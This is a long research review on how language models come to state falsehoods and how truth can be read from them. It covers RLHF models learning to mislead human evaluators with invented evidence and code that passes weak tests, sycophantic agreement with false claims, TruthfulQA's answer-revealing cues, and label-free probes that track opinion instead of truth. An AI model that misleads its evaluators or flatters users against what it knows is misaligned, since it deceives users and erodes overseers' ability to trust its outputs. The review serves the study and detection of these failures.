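| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' outputs were correct barely more often than before this training. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after it, so the increase is not due to a change in which questions the model failed. People had not become careless either, since in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the newer model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

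Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer might start by defending one choice and end up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed every test that people wrote. In one example, the program written after training passed 27% of the benchmark's own tests and the one written before passed 58%, but only the earlier program failed the evaluator's first test.

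A reporter that simulates the evaluator predicts a verdict without changing the evidence. The models in this experiment also supplied part of the evidence, namely the argument or the program. When a model supplies what the evaluator judges, training can reward it for causing the evaluator's mistakes as well as for predicting them.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correct answers. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The defect in the reward therefore accounts for much of the effect.

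### The dispute over the missing text

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the defect was larger than the original paper disclosed. They set out to extend the reading experiment and noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They examined the code and found that it cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens. When they used GPT-4o to compare the cut and full stories, it classified about 86 to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story.

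A model in this position could seldom identify the right answer, and the right answer could affect its reward only through how the argument sounded. Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full stories, a newer model and an instruction to reason step by step, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

They also cut the text again while keeping the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they had expected, but it did not fall as the reward rose, whereas in the original set-up it had. The missing text explains why the model could not learn to be accurate, but it does not fully explain why the original model became less accurate. The choice of model or the reasoning step must also have contributed, and they did not separate the effects of the two.

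The critics' evidence is also limited, because they reran only one of the three set-ups, did not repeat the study with people, and checked the programming task only briefly. In that task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The critics accept that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strongly ordinary training brings it about. The original researchers replied that they limited what the evaluator saw deliberately, since real evaluators also lack the time to read everything. The critics answer that the original paper doesn't mention these limits and presents its training as standard practice.

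The measurements of people's judgements remain valid, because people did accept more wrong answers from these models. But the reading task is a poor test of whether a model abandons what it knows to please an evaluator, because the model usually didn't have the information. This may also have contributed to another result. Wen and colleagues tested a type of probe that had almost perfectly detected faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on their own model. They conclude that such probes may fail on misleading behavior that nobody intended. However, a probe also fails when the model has no knowledge to find, whereas the "quirky" models described earlier had learned the correct answers from Alice's examples.

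*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related effect without using these reading tasks. RLHF greatly increased the share of a model's replies that received the highest satisfaction rating, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading. These counts of misleading language do not measure how many false beliefs the evaluators formed.

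*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares versions 3.1 and 3.3 of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which have the same base model but different post-training. Version 3.3 agreed with users' false claims about a tenth as often as version 3.1. Yet the share of internal components involved in both this kind of agreement and lying hardly changed, and the paper concludes that the error-detecting signal persisted. If so, post-training mostly changed whether that signal affected the model's answers.

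### Telling the model who is judging

If a model can detect an error and still agree with it, a developer might try to make its agreement depend on a description of the evaluator. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, add such a description to every training prompt. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any who supplied the training signal. The descriptions turn one source of labels into many, as in the earlier idea of telling the reporter which evaluator wrote each label. Here, though, the developer asks for the answer of an evaluator who wrote none of the labels.

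In their arithmetic experiment, a user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model replies that it is correct or incorrect. Half of the proposed answers are wrong. The reward depends on a number s that represents how much the evaluator likes agreement.

| | Model replies "correct" | Model replies "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User's answer is right | The larger of 1 and s | 0 |
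| User's answer is wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and appeared in the prompt as a "suggestibility level" from 33% to 100%. For testing, Harris and colleagues set the level to 0%. They compared the method with two alternatives: training without labels, and training on shuffled labels that had no relation to the reward. They ran each version nine times.

| | False agreement | Accuracy |
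|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The first row adds up to 100%, so false agreement seems to be a share of all questions, half of which contain a wrong answer. If so, the original model accepted about 95% of the wrong answers. The averages in the last row combine two different outcomes. Six of the nine runs learned to follow the label, while the other three still agreed about as often as the original model.

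The reward explains why training without labels changed so little. Over the whole range of s, agreeing with a wrong answer gets an average reward of 1, the same as a truthful correction. The truthful model and the flatterer therefore did equally well, much like the direct translator and the human simulator on easy cases, and the original model was already a flatterer. With correct labels, the model can distinguish the cases where agreeing gets the higher reward from those where correcting does.

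They also mean that the training already contained evaluators who preferred the truth. Correcting the user earns more than agreeing whenever s is below 1, which was true for half of the training range. A model that learned "correct the user when the level is below 67%" would pass the test at 0% without any concept of an ideal evaluator. Harris and colleagues also chose which version of each model to keep by testing the versions at a low level outside the training range. The SmartVault's owner could not do the same for the hard cases, because nobody could check the answers.

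In their other experiment, they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on political articles written from strongly or moderately progressive or conservative viewpoints, each with a label naming its viewpoint. They then gave the model the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. Another language model judged that it treated requests from the two sides evenly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels.

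The model had scored 82.0% before any of this training, though it also refused more requests then. The labels reversed a little less than half of the drop caused by the slanted articles. The judge and the model that wrote the articles were both Anthropic Claude models, so Harris and colleagues treat the result only as an indication of the effect's direction.

Neither experiment required knowledge that the evaluators lacked. The original model could presumably add single digits, and it could write even-handedly before the training made it worse at this. "Unbiased" lies between the progressive and conservative labels, so the model did not have to go beyond the range of viewpoints it was trained on.

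In the SmartVault example, the labels might record that one evaluator saw a single camera and another saw three. The owner would then ask for the answer that someone who sees everything would give. One reporter could have learned to use the predictor's knowledge to work out what an observer with the described access would find. Another could have learned how the actual evaluators behaved, and respond to the new label by imitating the best of them. Both reporters fit all the training data, but only the first would report that the diamond is gone when a plan fools all three cameras.

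Harris and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that a model may treat a label as a clue to which real evaluation procedure is in use and give little weight to a procedure that has never existed. They are uncertain, but think a model would take even a hypothetical evaluator somewhat seriously because descriptions were informative throughout its training. They also argue that accurately describing the flaws in feedback is easier than giving accurate feedback. That seems right for flaws developers know about, such as a preference for agreement, but nobody could write a label for the transistor attack, because no human knows about it.

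A harder version of the arithmetic experiment would train only with s above 1, so that every evaluator in training preferred flattery, and then test the model at 0%. Success would show that a model can follow a trend in the labels beyond the range it was trained on, even though training never rewarded the truth. For the SmartVault, the test would also have to use facts that the model knows but none of its evaluators could have discovered.

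## What pretrained models say when most writers are wrong

Researchers don't choose who is wrong, or about what, in the web pages used to train an ordinary language model, as they do when they plant authors in a training text. To test whether the model repeats people's mistakes, they have to guess what those mistakes are and ask about them. Lin and colleagues did this in 2021 with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The models they tested are long out of date, but TruthfulQA became a standard test, and researchers still use it to check methods for finding the truth inside a model.

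### Choosing and judging the questions

Lin and colleagues wrote questions that they expected some people to answer falsely. They tested these on the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and discarded any that it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used this experience to write another 380 questions without testing them on the model. More than half of the questions were therefore selected because GPT-3 found them difficult, so its score doesn't show how often it erred in ordinary use.

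An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted, as did a true but irrelevant remark. The researchers therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. They graded the answers themselves and trained a smaller GPT-3 model to imitate their verdicts on truth, which it did with 90 to 96% accuracy.

The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. The human figures were 94% and 87%, but they come from one participant who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. They show that a person can find the answers by looking things up, but they don't measure what a typical writer believes.

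### Why larger models scored lower

Larger language models generally did worse on TruthfulQA than smaller ones in the same family, although larger models do better on most tests. Lin and colleagues had predicted this for imitative falsehoods, which a model should repeat more often as it learns its training text better. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model explained what a mirror is, while the largest said that you will have seven years of bad luck.

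These are the percentages for the four sizes of GPT-3. The last column divides the true and informative answers by all the informative ones.

| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | Share of informative answers that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 | 19.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 | 22.4 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 | 20.2 |
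| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 | 18.6 |

The last column hardly changes. Much of the smallest model's higher score came from answers with no substance, and its substantive answers were wrong about as often as the largest model's. The decline in the first column is therefore weaker evidence of growing imitation than it looks.

In a multiple-choice version of the test, a model can't score by being vague. Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model gave to the true and false reference answers. Larger models again did worse. GPT-J, with six billion parameters, was 12% less truthful than a related model with 125 million. None of the models did significantly better than random guessing.

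Odd wording might also have caused the wrong answers, rather than popular errors the models had learned. Lin and colleagues tested this by changing one to three words in each question, turning it into ordinary trivia or common sense while keeping its form. Larger models did better on these control questions, so the form of the questions was not the problem. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores. The decline also appeared in GPT-J and its smaller relatives, which had not been used to choose the questions. Lin and colleagues concluded that imitative falsehoods made up a substantial part of the errors, though they found it harder to rule out weaknesses that depend on a question's meaning instead of its wording.

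### Newer models

The decline did not last. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report multiple-choice results for several models released after the test first came out, including OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained on people's preferences, and DeepMind's Gopher, whose training text had been filtered more heavily for scientific sources. At large sizes these models improved again as they grew, but so slowly that a straight-line extrapolation predicted a score of only 48% for an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters. Lin and colleagues correctly expected faster progress in practice.

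In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025), Evans, Chua and Lin released a version in which the model chooses between one correct and one incorrect answer. They judged that the strongest model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance, although nobody had measured human performance on this version. That model is now more than two years old, and the public llm-stats leaderboard provides little information about its successors. The highest TruthfulQA score there in May 2026 was 66.9%, from a model with only eight billion parameters, according to *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026).

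Post-training accounts for part of the improvement. Evans and colleagues note that, on TruthfulQA, base models score well below chat models that do equally well on general tests of ability. But they say that larger base models now seem to do better on TruthfulQA than smaller ones. This is surprising if a base model simply matches how often writers make each mistake.

The author mixture allows two explanations. Developers may have changed p(z), the share of each type of writer, by selecting more careful sources, or larger models may infer more from the context. For example, the question "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" may appear more often on pages that correct the misconception than in casual conversation, and a model that has learned this pattern would give more weight to writers who know the answer. Contamination is a third possible explanation. *BenchMarker* (2026), a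 toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, detected 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online, where they could have entered the training text together with their answers.

*BenchMarker* found that removing contaminated questions from the 12 tests it examined did not change how models ranked against each other. Contamination could still raise every model's score without changing the order.

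### A test that gives away its answers

Another weakness of the multiple-choice scores is that, in the original version, several of the wrong answers to a question often had the same meaning. If two of four options are paraphrases of the claim that the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about smoking marijuana, neither can be the only correct one. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) calculated that simple rules of this kind could reach 79.6% accuracy without using the question.

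The researcher Alex Turner, whose forum name is TurnTrout, wrote the analysis that prompted the two-option version. Evans and colleagues found that nearly all models did better with two options than with many, which suggests the models had not been relying on these tricks.

Even with only two options, the wording of the answers gives clues about which is true. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, covering negation, hedging, length and vocabulary. It never saw the questions and had no knowledge of the world, but it correctly classified 68.9% of the answers as true or false. Most of this accuracy came from negation, because correct answers often begin by denying something. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that the cue is partly legitimate, since the truthful reply to a question about a superstition is often "no".

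They also cite Chandak and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model with four billion parameters to choose answers without seeing the question and reached 83% accuracy. This figure is harder to interpret because the model may have used real knowledge as well as clues in the answers. For example, a model can recognise that a broken mirror doesn't bring bad luck without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* makes the same general point, that high accuracy without the question exaggerates a test's flaws unless one also examines why the model succeeds.

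Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that most gave away the answer, leaving 476 of 790. Their classifier's accuracy on these fell to 52.2%. The 14 open models ranked in much the same order on the smaller set as on the original, with a correlation of 0.915.

The clues matter most to anyone who uses TruthfulQA as training data for a truth detector. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new questions and answers on similar misconceptions with the clues reversed, so that the false answers were long, hedged and negative and the true ones were bare assertions. A second model and then a person checked which answers were true. A classifier trained on the full TruthfulQA, using the internal representations of a small Llama model, was right on only 26.7% of the new questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on the cleaned questions instead raised its accuracy to 45.0%.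 With SmolLM2, another small model, accuracy rose from 42.7% to 63.4%. The classifiers trained on the full TruthfulQA had evidently learned something about how its true answers are written.

### Prompts that ask for the truth

TruthfulQA also contains an early test of persona conditioning. Lin and colleagues gave the largest GPT-3 model several prompts, including a "helpful" one that encouraged truthful answers and a "harmful" one that discouraged them.

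| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions and answers (the default) | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| Long-form | 35.7 | 86.9 | 24.0 |
| Chat | 47.5 | 75.0 | 23.3 |
| Helpful | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| Harmful | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 |

The helpful prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers, almost entirely by raising the share that were true but uninformative from 2.2% to 36.7%. The share that were both true and informative rose by only about three points. In terms of the author mixture, the prompt shifted weight towards writers who decline to answer, much more than towards writers who know the answer. The harmful prompt had a clearer effect on content, cutting the share of true and informative answers by two fifths. In this model, it was therefore easier to bring out people's errors than their knowledge.

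Developers of today's assistants often try something more specific: they tell the model that it is a doctor or a lawyer in a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024), cited in *Another Blueprint In The Wall* (2026), states in its subtitle that personas in system prompts do not improve the performance of language models. If that holds for factual questions, there could be several reasons, with different implications for persona conditioning.

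Post-training may already have moved most of the weight to well-informed writers, which would leave less room for a textbook-like passage to improve the answer. In the knuckle example, such a passage raised the probability of the true answer from 41% to 78%. If an assistant instead starts with 90% of the weight on experts and 10% on ordinary writers, it gives the true answer 88.5% of the time, and the same passage raises this only to about 94%.

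The instruction may also be a poor clue to the writer's expertise. Anyone can write "You are a doctor", whereas few people who aren't doctors can write a page of a medical textbook, and the sentence can introduce a game or a story as easily as medical advice. If experts were only twice as likely as other people to be writing after such a sentence, the probability of the true answer in the original example would rise from 41% to 50%. A model might also recognise the persona and ignore it, just as some models in the experiments on conflicting sources identified the more reliable source without following it. A persona also can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

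A low score with an expert persona can't by itself distinguish these explanations, but comparisons could. If post-training has already provided the gain that an expert context would give, a base model should benefit more from that context than the assistant made from it. If the wording is the problem, a passage that only an expert would write should help where a job title does not. If the model lacks the fact, neither should help, and a probe of its activations should not find the fact.

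### Searching for truth by consistency

Prompts change a model's output. In 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to read the answer from the model's activations instead, using a probe trained without labels for which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method takes a yes-or-no question and makes two versions, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". It records the network's activations for each and subtracts the average for all the "yes" versions or all the "no" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Training minimizes

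(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over the questions. The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalizes indecision. A probe that always answered one half would satisfy the first term, but it would have a loss of 0.25 because of the second.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method did better on ten varied datasets than asking the model directly. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ throughout leaves the loss unchanged, so the method can separate answers into two groups but needs one piece of outside information to determine which group is true.

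A deeper problem is that the formula gives zero loss to any rule that answers every question with a definite yes or no, whatever the rule is about. On the question of whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a probe for the truth gives "yes" a probability of 0 and "no" a probability of 1. A probe for what someone who believes it does would say gives the reverse, and its loss is also zero. In the SmartVault, a probe for whether the diamond is on the pedestal has zero loss, and so does a probe for whether the evaluator thinks it is. A cautious predictor might represent the beliefs of a guard and a thief, and each of these would also be consistent.

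Popular opinion is easier to exclude than a single person's opinion. A probe that reported the share of writers who support each answer to the knuckle question would give 0.59 and 0.41. These add up to one, but the second term gives a loss of about 0.17. Checks across several questions could also expose a majority view. Suppose that one writer believes two claims, a second believes only the first and a third believes only the second. Most accept each claim but reject the statement that both are true, so the majority view is inconsistent even though each writer is consistent. Consistency checks can therefore help separate the truth from an average of many writers, but an evaluator who reasons carefully from misleading observations would pass them all.

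The method can still work if the truth is easier to find in the activations than the alternatives. A linear probe can only use distinctions that the network represents in a simple enough form, and if there are few of these, truth may be the most prominent one among the answers. According to Canavan and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that when truth is not the most prominent distinction, the probe can instead track whether an answer agrees with the opinion of a character in the prompt.

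### Labels that predict each other

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) has a model produce its own training labels. The algorithm, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of true and false labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. It measures this predictability by hiding each label in turn and computing the probability the model assigns to it, given all the other labelled examples.

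The model then trains on the labels the search found. According to Canavan and colleagues' summary of the work, this matched fine-tuning on correct labels when the training sets were small. On TruthfulQA, one of the tests, the method rivalled human labels. So a pretrained model can apparently tell popular misconceptions from facts without being told which are which.

It is less clear why the search should find the truth, since someone who believes every superstition would also produce labels that predict each other. One possible reason is that people who sort statements into true and false, such as fact-checkers and quiz writers, are usually trying to get it right. A model can infer from a list of labelled examples what sort of person labelled them. If the explanation is right, the format itself would lead the model to give more weight to careful writers, and the method would be a form of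 persona conditioning that doesn't name the persona.

The wording of TruthfulQA may also have helped. An informal follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *How does an LLM explain it's unsupervised labelling of TruthfulQA?*, used a language model to explain the labels that such a search had produced for the newer version. The explanation relied heavily on a contrast between "nuanced" and "exaggerated" answers. This is one person's experiment, but it agrees with what Namjoo and colleagues found about negation and hedging. If true answers have a recognisable style, labels based on style will predict each other very well.

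### When another feature is more salient than truth

Canavan and colleagues built datasets to test whether such methods depend on favourable conditions. They compared two approaches on pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Unsupervised methods use no labels for the task. The other approach is to train a probe on easy labelled questions, here about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it works on harder ones.

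In one experiment, the model had to decide which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. The researchers added a sentence saying that a professor had given a certain answer, which they chose at random to be right or wrong. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers instead changed the punctuation of one solution, most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy, and when they changed the tense, most stayed within two. The professor's opinion seems to have been more salient than punctuation or tense, and it is the kind of feature that worries people about a human simulator.

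Canavan and colleagues also used political statements that fact-checkers had rated, each labeled for accuracy and political leaning. They asked the model whether each statement was factually correct. Nearly all the methods produced labels that agreed more with the statements' political leaning than with their accuracy. The exceptions combined many probes, each for a different direction in which the activations varied. On comments from news sites, most methods tracked toxicity about as much as sexual explicitness, or more, even when the prompt asked only about sexual explicitness.

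The researchers tried the combined probes because, even if the most salient feature is the wrong one, one of several others might be the truth. They also trained a probe on consistency and easy labelled questions together, so that the labels would rule out irrelevant features. Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither was reliable, and no method did well on all the datasets.

Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that fine-tune the model, so their results don't directly contradict those of Wen, Ankner and colleagues. They did test a related method that needs less compute. It puts the model's own labels into a prompt and repeats the process, and earlier work found its labels about as accurate as those from internal coherence maximization. The method avoided the trap in the news comments but not the one in the political statements.

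### Answers that somebody had already written

Every question in TruthfulQA comes with a source, often a Wikipedia page, that supports the correct answer. For example, someone had written that cracking knuckles is harmless, and that text was probably in the models' training data. Better prompts, post-training and label-free searches can all work on such questions by giving more weight to what informed writers said. The political statements had also been fact-checked, and the mathematics problems had known solutions. When a method succeeds on these datasets, we can't tell from its score whether it found the truth or what informed writers said, because both give the same answers.

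They differ only where no writer knew the answer. Canavan and colleagues came closest to this situation in two further experiments, but did not quite reach it in either.

The first mixed the mathematics problems with political claims that have no objectively correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. The researchers measured how much of the variation in the truth scores came from the mathematics, where 50% would mean equal confidence in both. Every method stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematical solutions well. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' own summary of the work, adds that the method based on repeated prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. Its confidence did not reveal that it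 was sorting these answers by political opinion rather than truth.

The second used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. This resembles the SmartVault because a real training set might contain few attacks or none. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The probe trained only on comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with the larger model and 0.67 with the smaller one.

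A probe that learns from numbers and then detects malicious software is a striking result, and the one we would hope for from a direct translator. But security experts have written a great deal about such attacks, so the model could have recognised them as an expert would. The researchers also mention that 58% of the safe sequences, and none of the malicious ones, included a command from a weaker model, so the probe may have picked up that difference instead.

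In all these experiments, the researchers could find the failures because they had the correct answers. An owner who used such a probe to detect attacks that no human understands would have no labels to check it against, and Canavan and colleagues warn that the probe could fail unnoticed until the failure became catastrophic.

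## From many authors to one assistant after post-training

A base model can continue a question about cracked knuckles in the voice of a doctor, a joker or an anxious parent, but post-training makes an assistant answer nearly every question in the same voice. A false answer from an assistant may therefore come from the people who wrote its training text or from whoever judged its answers during post-training.

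### Whose mistake a false answer is

Andreas's view that beliefs belong to the individuals a model represents, and not to the model as a whole, is one version of the simulator view. Andreas was mainly concerned with how a model infers the author of a document. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described models such as GPT-3 as simulators that can produce many different characters, and focused mainly on the difference between a simulator and its characters. In 2023 Shanahan and colleagues described a chatbot's conversation as role play, and focused mainly on the part the chatbot plays. In all three versions, a false statement belongs to the speaker the model is simulating. If that speaker believes the story about knuckles and would repeat it, a model that produces the story has predicted the speaker correctly.

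Some false statements need another explanation. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story in which a character claims that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may share the mistake. The number might also have nothing to do with the character, for example if the author is hiding a coded message in the dialogue. Marks and colleagues think only this last case would count against treating a model's output as a character's speech. GPT-3's answer about knuckles resembles the first case, and its failed multiplication resembles the second, because the model could not have written a character who got the answer right.

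Beth Barnes, in *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs*, doubts that the simulator view adds much to saying that a model predicts the next token of its training data. She thinks asking what the data contain is more important. Barnes points out that a model prompted for the result of an expensive experiment nobody has run might predict what people would have written if they had made the result up. Someone who pictures a simulated world might instead expect the model to output the actual result.

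She also describes a prompt that asks what a blog post says but includes only its title. The model describes the contents anyway. Barnes thinks this happens partly because some training documents are missing text that was inside an image or that a program stripped out. She had heard someone argue that no training could teach a model to tell such an invention from a real quotation, since it simulates a person reading a post in both cases. She disagrees, because copying words from the context and inventing them are different computations. If she is right, the simulator view can lead people to overlook information that the network has.

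### Honest characters and invented films

A forum post from February 2023, *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating*, supports Barnes with a small test of ChatGPT. The test asked for reviews of invented films in the voices of characters known for telling the truth, such as Spock from *Star Trek*. An honest character should admit that he has never heard of the film, but ChatGPT's characters reviewed the films as though they had seen them. The post argues that this happens because people who haven't seen a film rarely answer questions about it, and hardly anyone asks about a film that doesn't exist. Admissions of ignorance about films are therefore rare, just as biographers rarely admit to not knowing a date of birth.

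One reader replied that ChatGPT was still simulating people, but a skewed sample of them, those who have an answer. This is consistent with the author mixture and leads to the same prediction as the post, so the two sides differ mainly in vocabulary. Another reader suggested that ChatGPT was simulating Spock in a world where the film exists, but conceded that one can probably rescue the simulator view this way whatever a model writes. If the view fits every possible output, we can't use it to predict whether a model will admit ignorance.

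A reader of Barnes's post gave a better defence. The phrase "next-token prediction" leaves out that the tokens come from many different people, so a model should behave differently when the context suggests a different writer. The reader also thought the simulator view corrects two common errors: treating a base model as a single agent with goals, and dismissing it as a parrot with no understanding.

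The film reviews show that persona conditioning needs more than an honest speaker. Either the speaker must also be in a position to know the answer, or the training text must include people who say when they don't know.

### Post-training as the choice of a character

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, apply the simulator view to assistants. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Each post-training example is evidence about this character, making the network more likely to simulate characters who would have given the desired reply and less likely to simulate those who wouldn't.

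If D stands for the post-training examples, the weight of a character z in the context c becomes proportional to p(z | c) × p(D | z). D changes the characters' weights in every conversation with the Assistant, while a textbook-like passage changes them in only one. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this view, in which training only reweights characters, is somewhat too strong for the evidence. They claim only that the Assistant's traits largely determine how an AI assistant behaves.

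One of the experiments they cite shows that changing a model's character can change what it treats as fact. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as though it were the 19th century, and stated that the United States has 38 states. The model presumably still had the information that there are 50, but it now answered as someone who used those bird names would.

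In another experiment, models that learned to insert security flaws into code also expressed a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. According to the persona selection model, the results differ because unrequested flaws suggest that the code's writer may be malicious, while requested flaws suggest that the writer is following instructions.

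Researchers had found these effects before Marks and colleagues named their model, so the effects are weaker evidence than successful predictions would be. One could also have predicted the opposite result, because most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. Bayes' rule partly answers this objection. Suppose 1% of programmers are malicious, and they are ten times as likely as the rest to write insecure code. Seeing such code raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 9%, so malice can become noticeably more common even if carelessness remains the more likely explanation.

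Other evidence comes from the models' activations. Lu and colleagues found a direction that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes can detect emotional content equally well in base models and their instruction-tuned versions. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) concludes that a base model should already contain all the ingredients of the Assistant, so researchers can learn about an assistant by examining its base model.

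The persona selection model also suggests that if mistaken evaluators approve of the story about knuckles, the assistant will be more likely to act as a character who believes it, and to express that character's other beliefs. This would fit Joshi and colleagues' finding that copies of Alpaca trained on untruthful answers became less truthful about other misconceptions. A human simulator could then be a sincere character who shares the evaluators' beliefs.

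### What the Assistant may not explain

Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an assistant's behavior the Assistant character explains. At one end of the range of possibilities they describe, the network is like an alien creature with goals of its own that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. In between, post-training might add a simple mechanism, called a router, that selects which character answers.

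A router could make an assistant deceptive even if none of its characters lie. Suppose a base model can simulate one person whose knowledge extends to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate the well-informed person lying about the Olympics. Or it might switch to the less informed person whenever the Olympics come up, and that person would sincerely deny knowing about them.

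A probe that detects lying could miss the second kind of model. A probe that detects the fact itself might still work, as Mallen and colleagues' probes did when their "quirky" models answered as Bob.

Marks and colleagues also found that the Assistant's preferences can affect text it isn't supposed to be writing. In their prompt, a user describes two tasks and says that a coin flip will decide between them. Heads means a dice problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water. The user then starts to report the result. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the prompt, its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

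The Assistant's preferences don't affect how a coin lands, so post-training had made the model's prediction of the coin flip worse. If the same network makes forecasts and reports them, training it to give better answers can also distort its forecasts.

Researchers have also found internal features that exist only after post-training, although in one study these made up less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues did not notice the persona selection model becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they think it could become much less useful as post-training grows further.

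### Measuring the loss of other voices

If post-training selects one character, the model should become worse at speaking as anyone else. Kang and colleagues tested this with seven pairs of open models, each a base model and its post-trained version. The models wrote a human speaker's next message in conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads, people's chats with AI systems and dialogues about planning a trip.

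The base models predicted the real messages about as accurately as their own. The post-trained models predicted their own messages very accurately and the real ones much less accurately. The researchers also compared whole sets of messages, using a score that equals 1 when model and human text are statistically indistinguishable. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on the three collections tested, and the post-trained models scored substantially lower.

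In one example, the simulated person had a list of wishes for a trip, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and the other speaker greeted them and asked how they were. The real person and the base model both replied that they were fine. The post-trained model added that it was in town for the day and wanted places with outdoor seating. Across model families, messages from post-trained models contained on average three to seven times as many wishes as messages from people or base models.

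The comparison is not perfectly even, because the base models continued the conversation while the post-trained models received a short instruction to act as the user. A more detailed prompt might have produced more natural replies. In one exception, post-training did not make a Qwen2.5 model worse at reproducing the order in which people make requests and give information.

Kang and colleagues conclude that after post-training, the weights on different personalities no longer depend much on the context. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) suggests that some dependence remains. When a post-trained model reads text written in another role, it at first predicts each token much worse than usual. Its predictions improve as evidence builds up that someone other than the Assistant is speaking. The Assistant therefore seems to start with a large weight that a long enough passage can reduce,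 which may be one reason a single sentence naming a profession has so little effect.

These measurements concern style and behavior, and a model could lose the ability to imitate most writers while keeping everything it learned from them. Kang and colleagues report that base and post-trained models both have difficulty excluding what they have learned when they play a less educated person. Base models reproduce typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them. These results are easier to explain if the network has one shared body of knowledge than if it has a separate model of each writer.

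### Traits that form early and last

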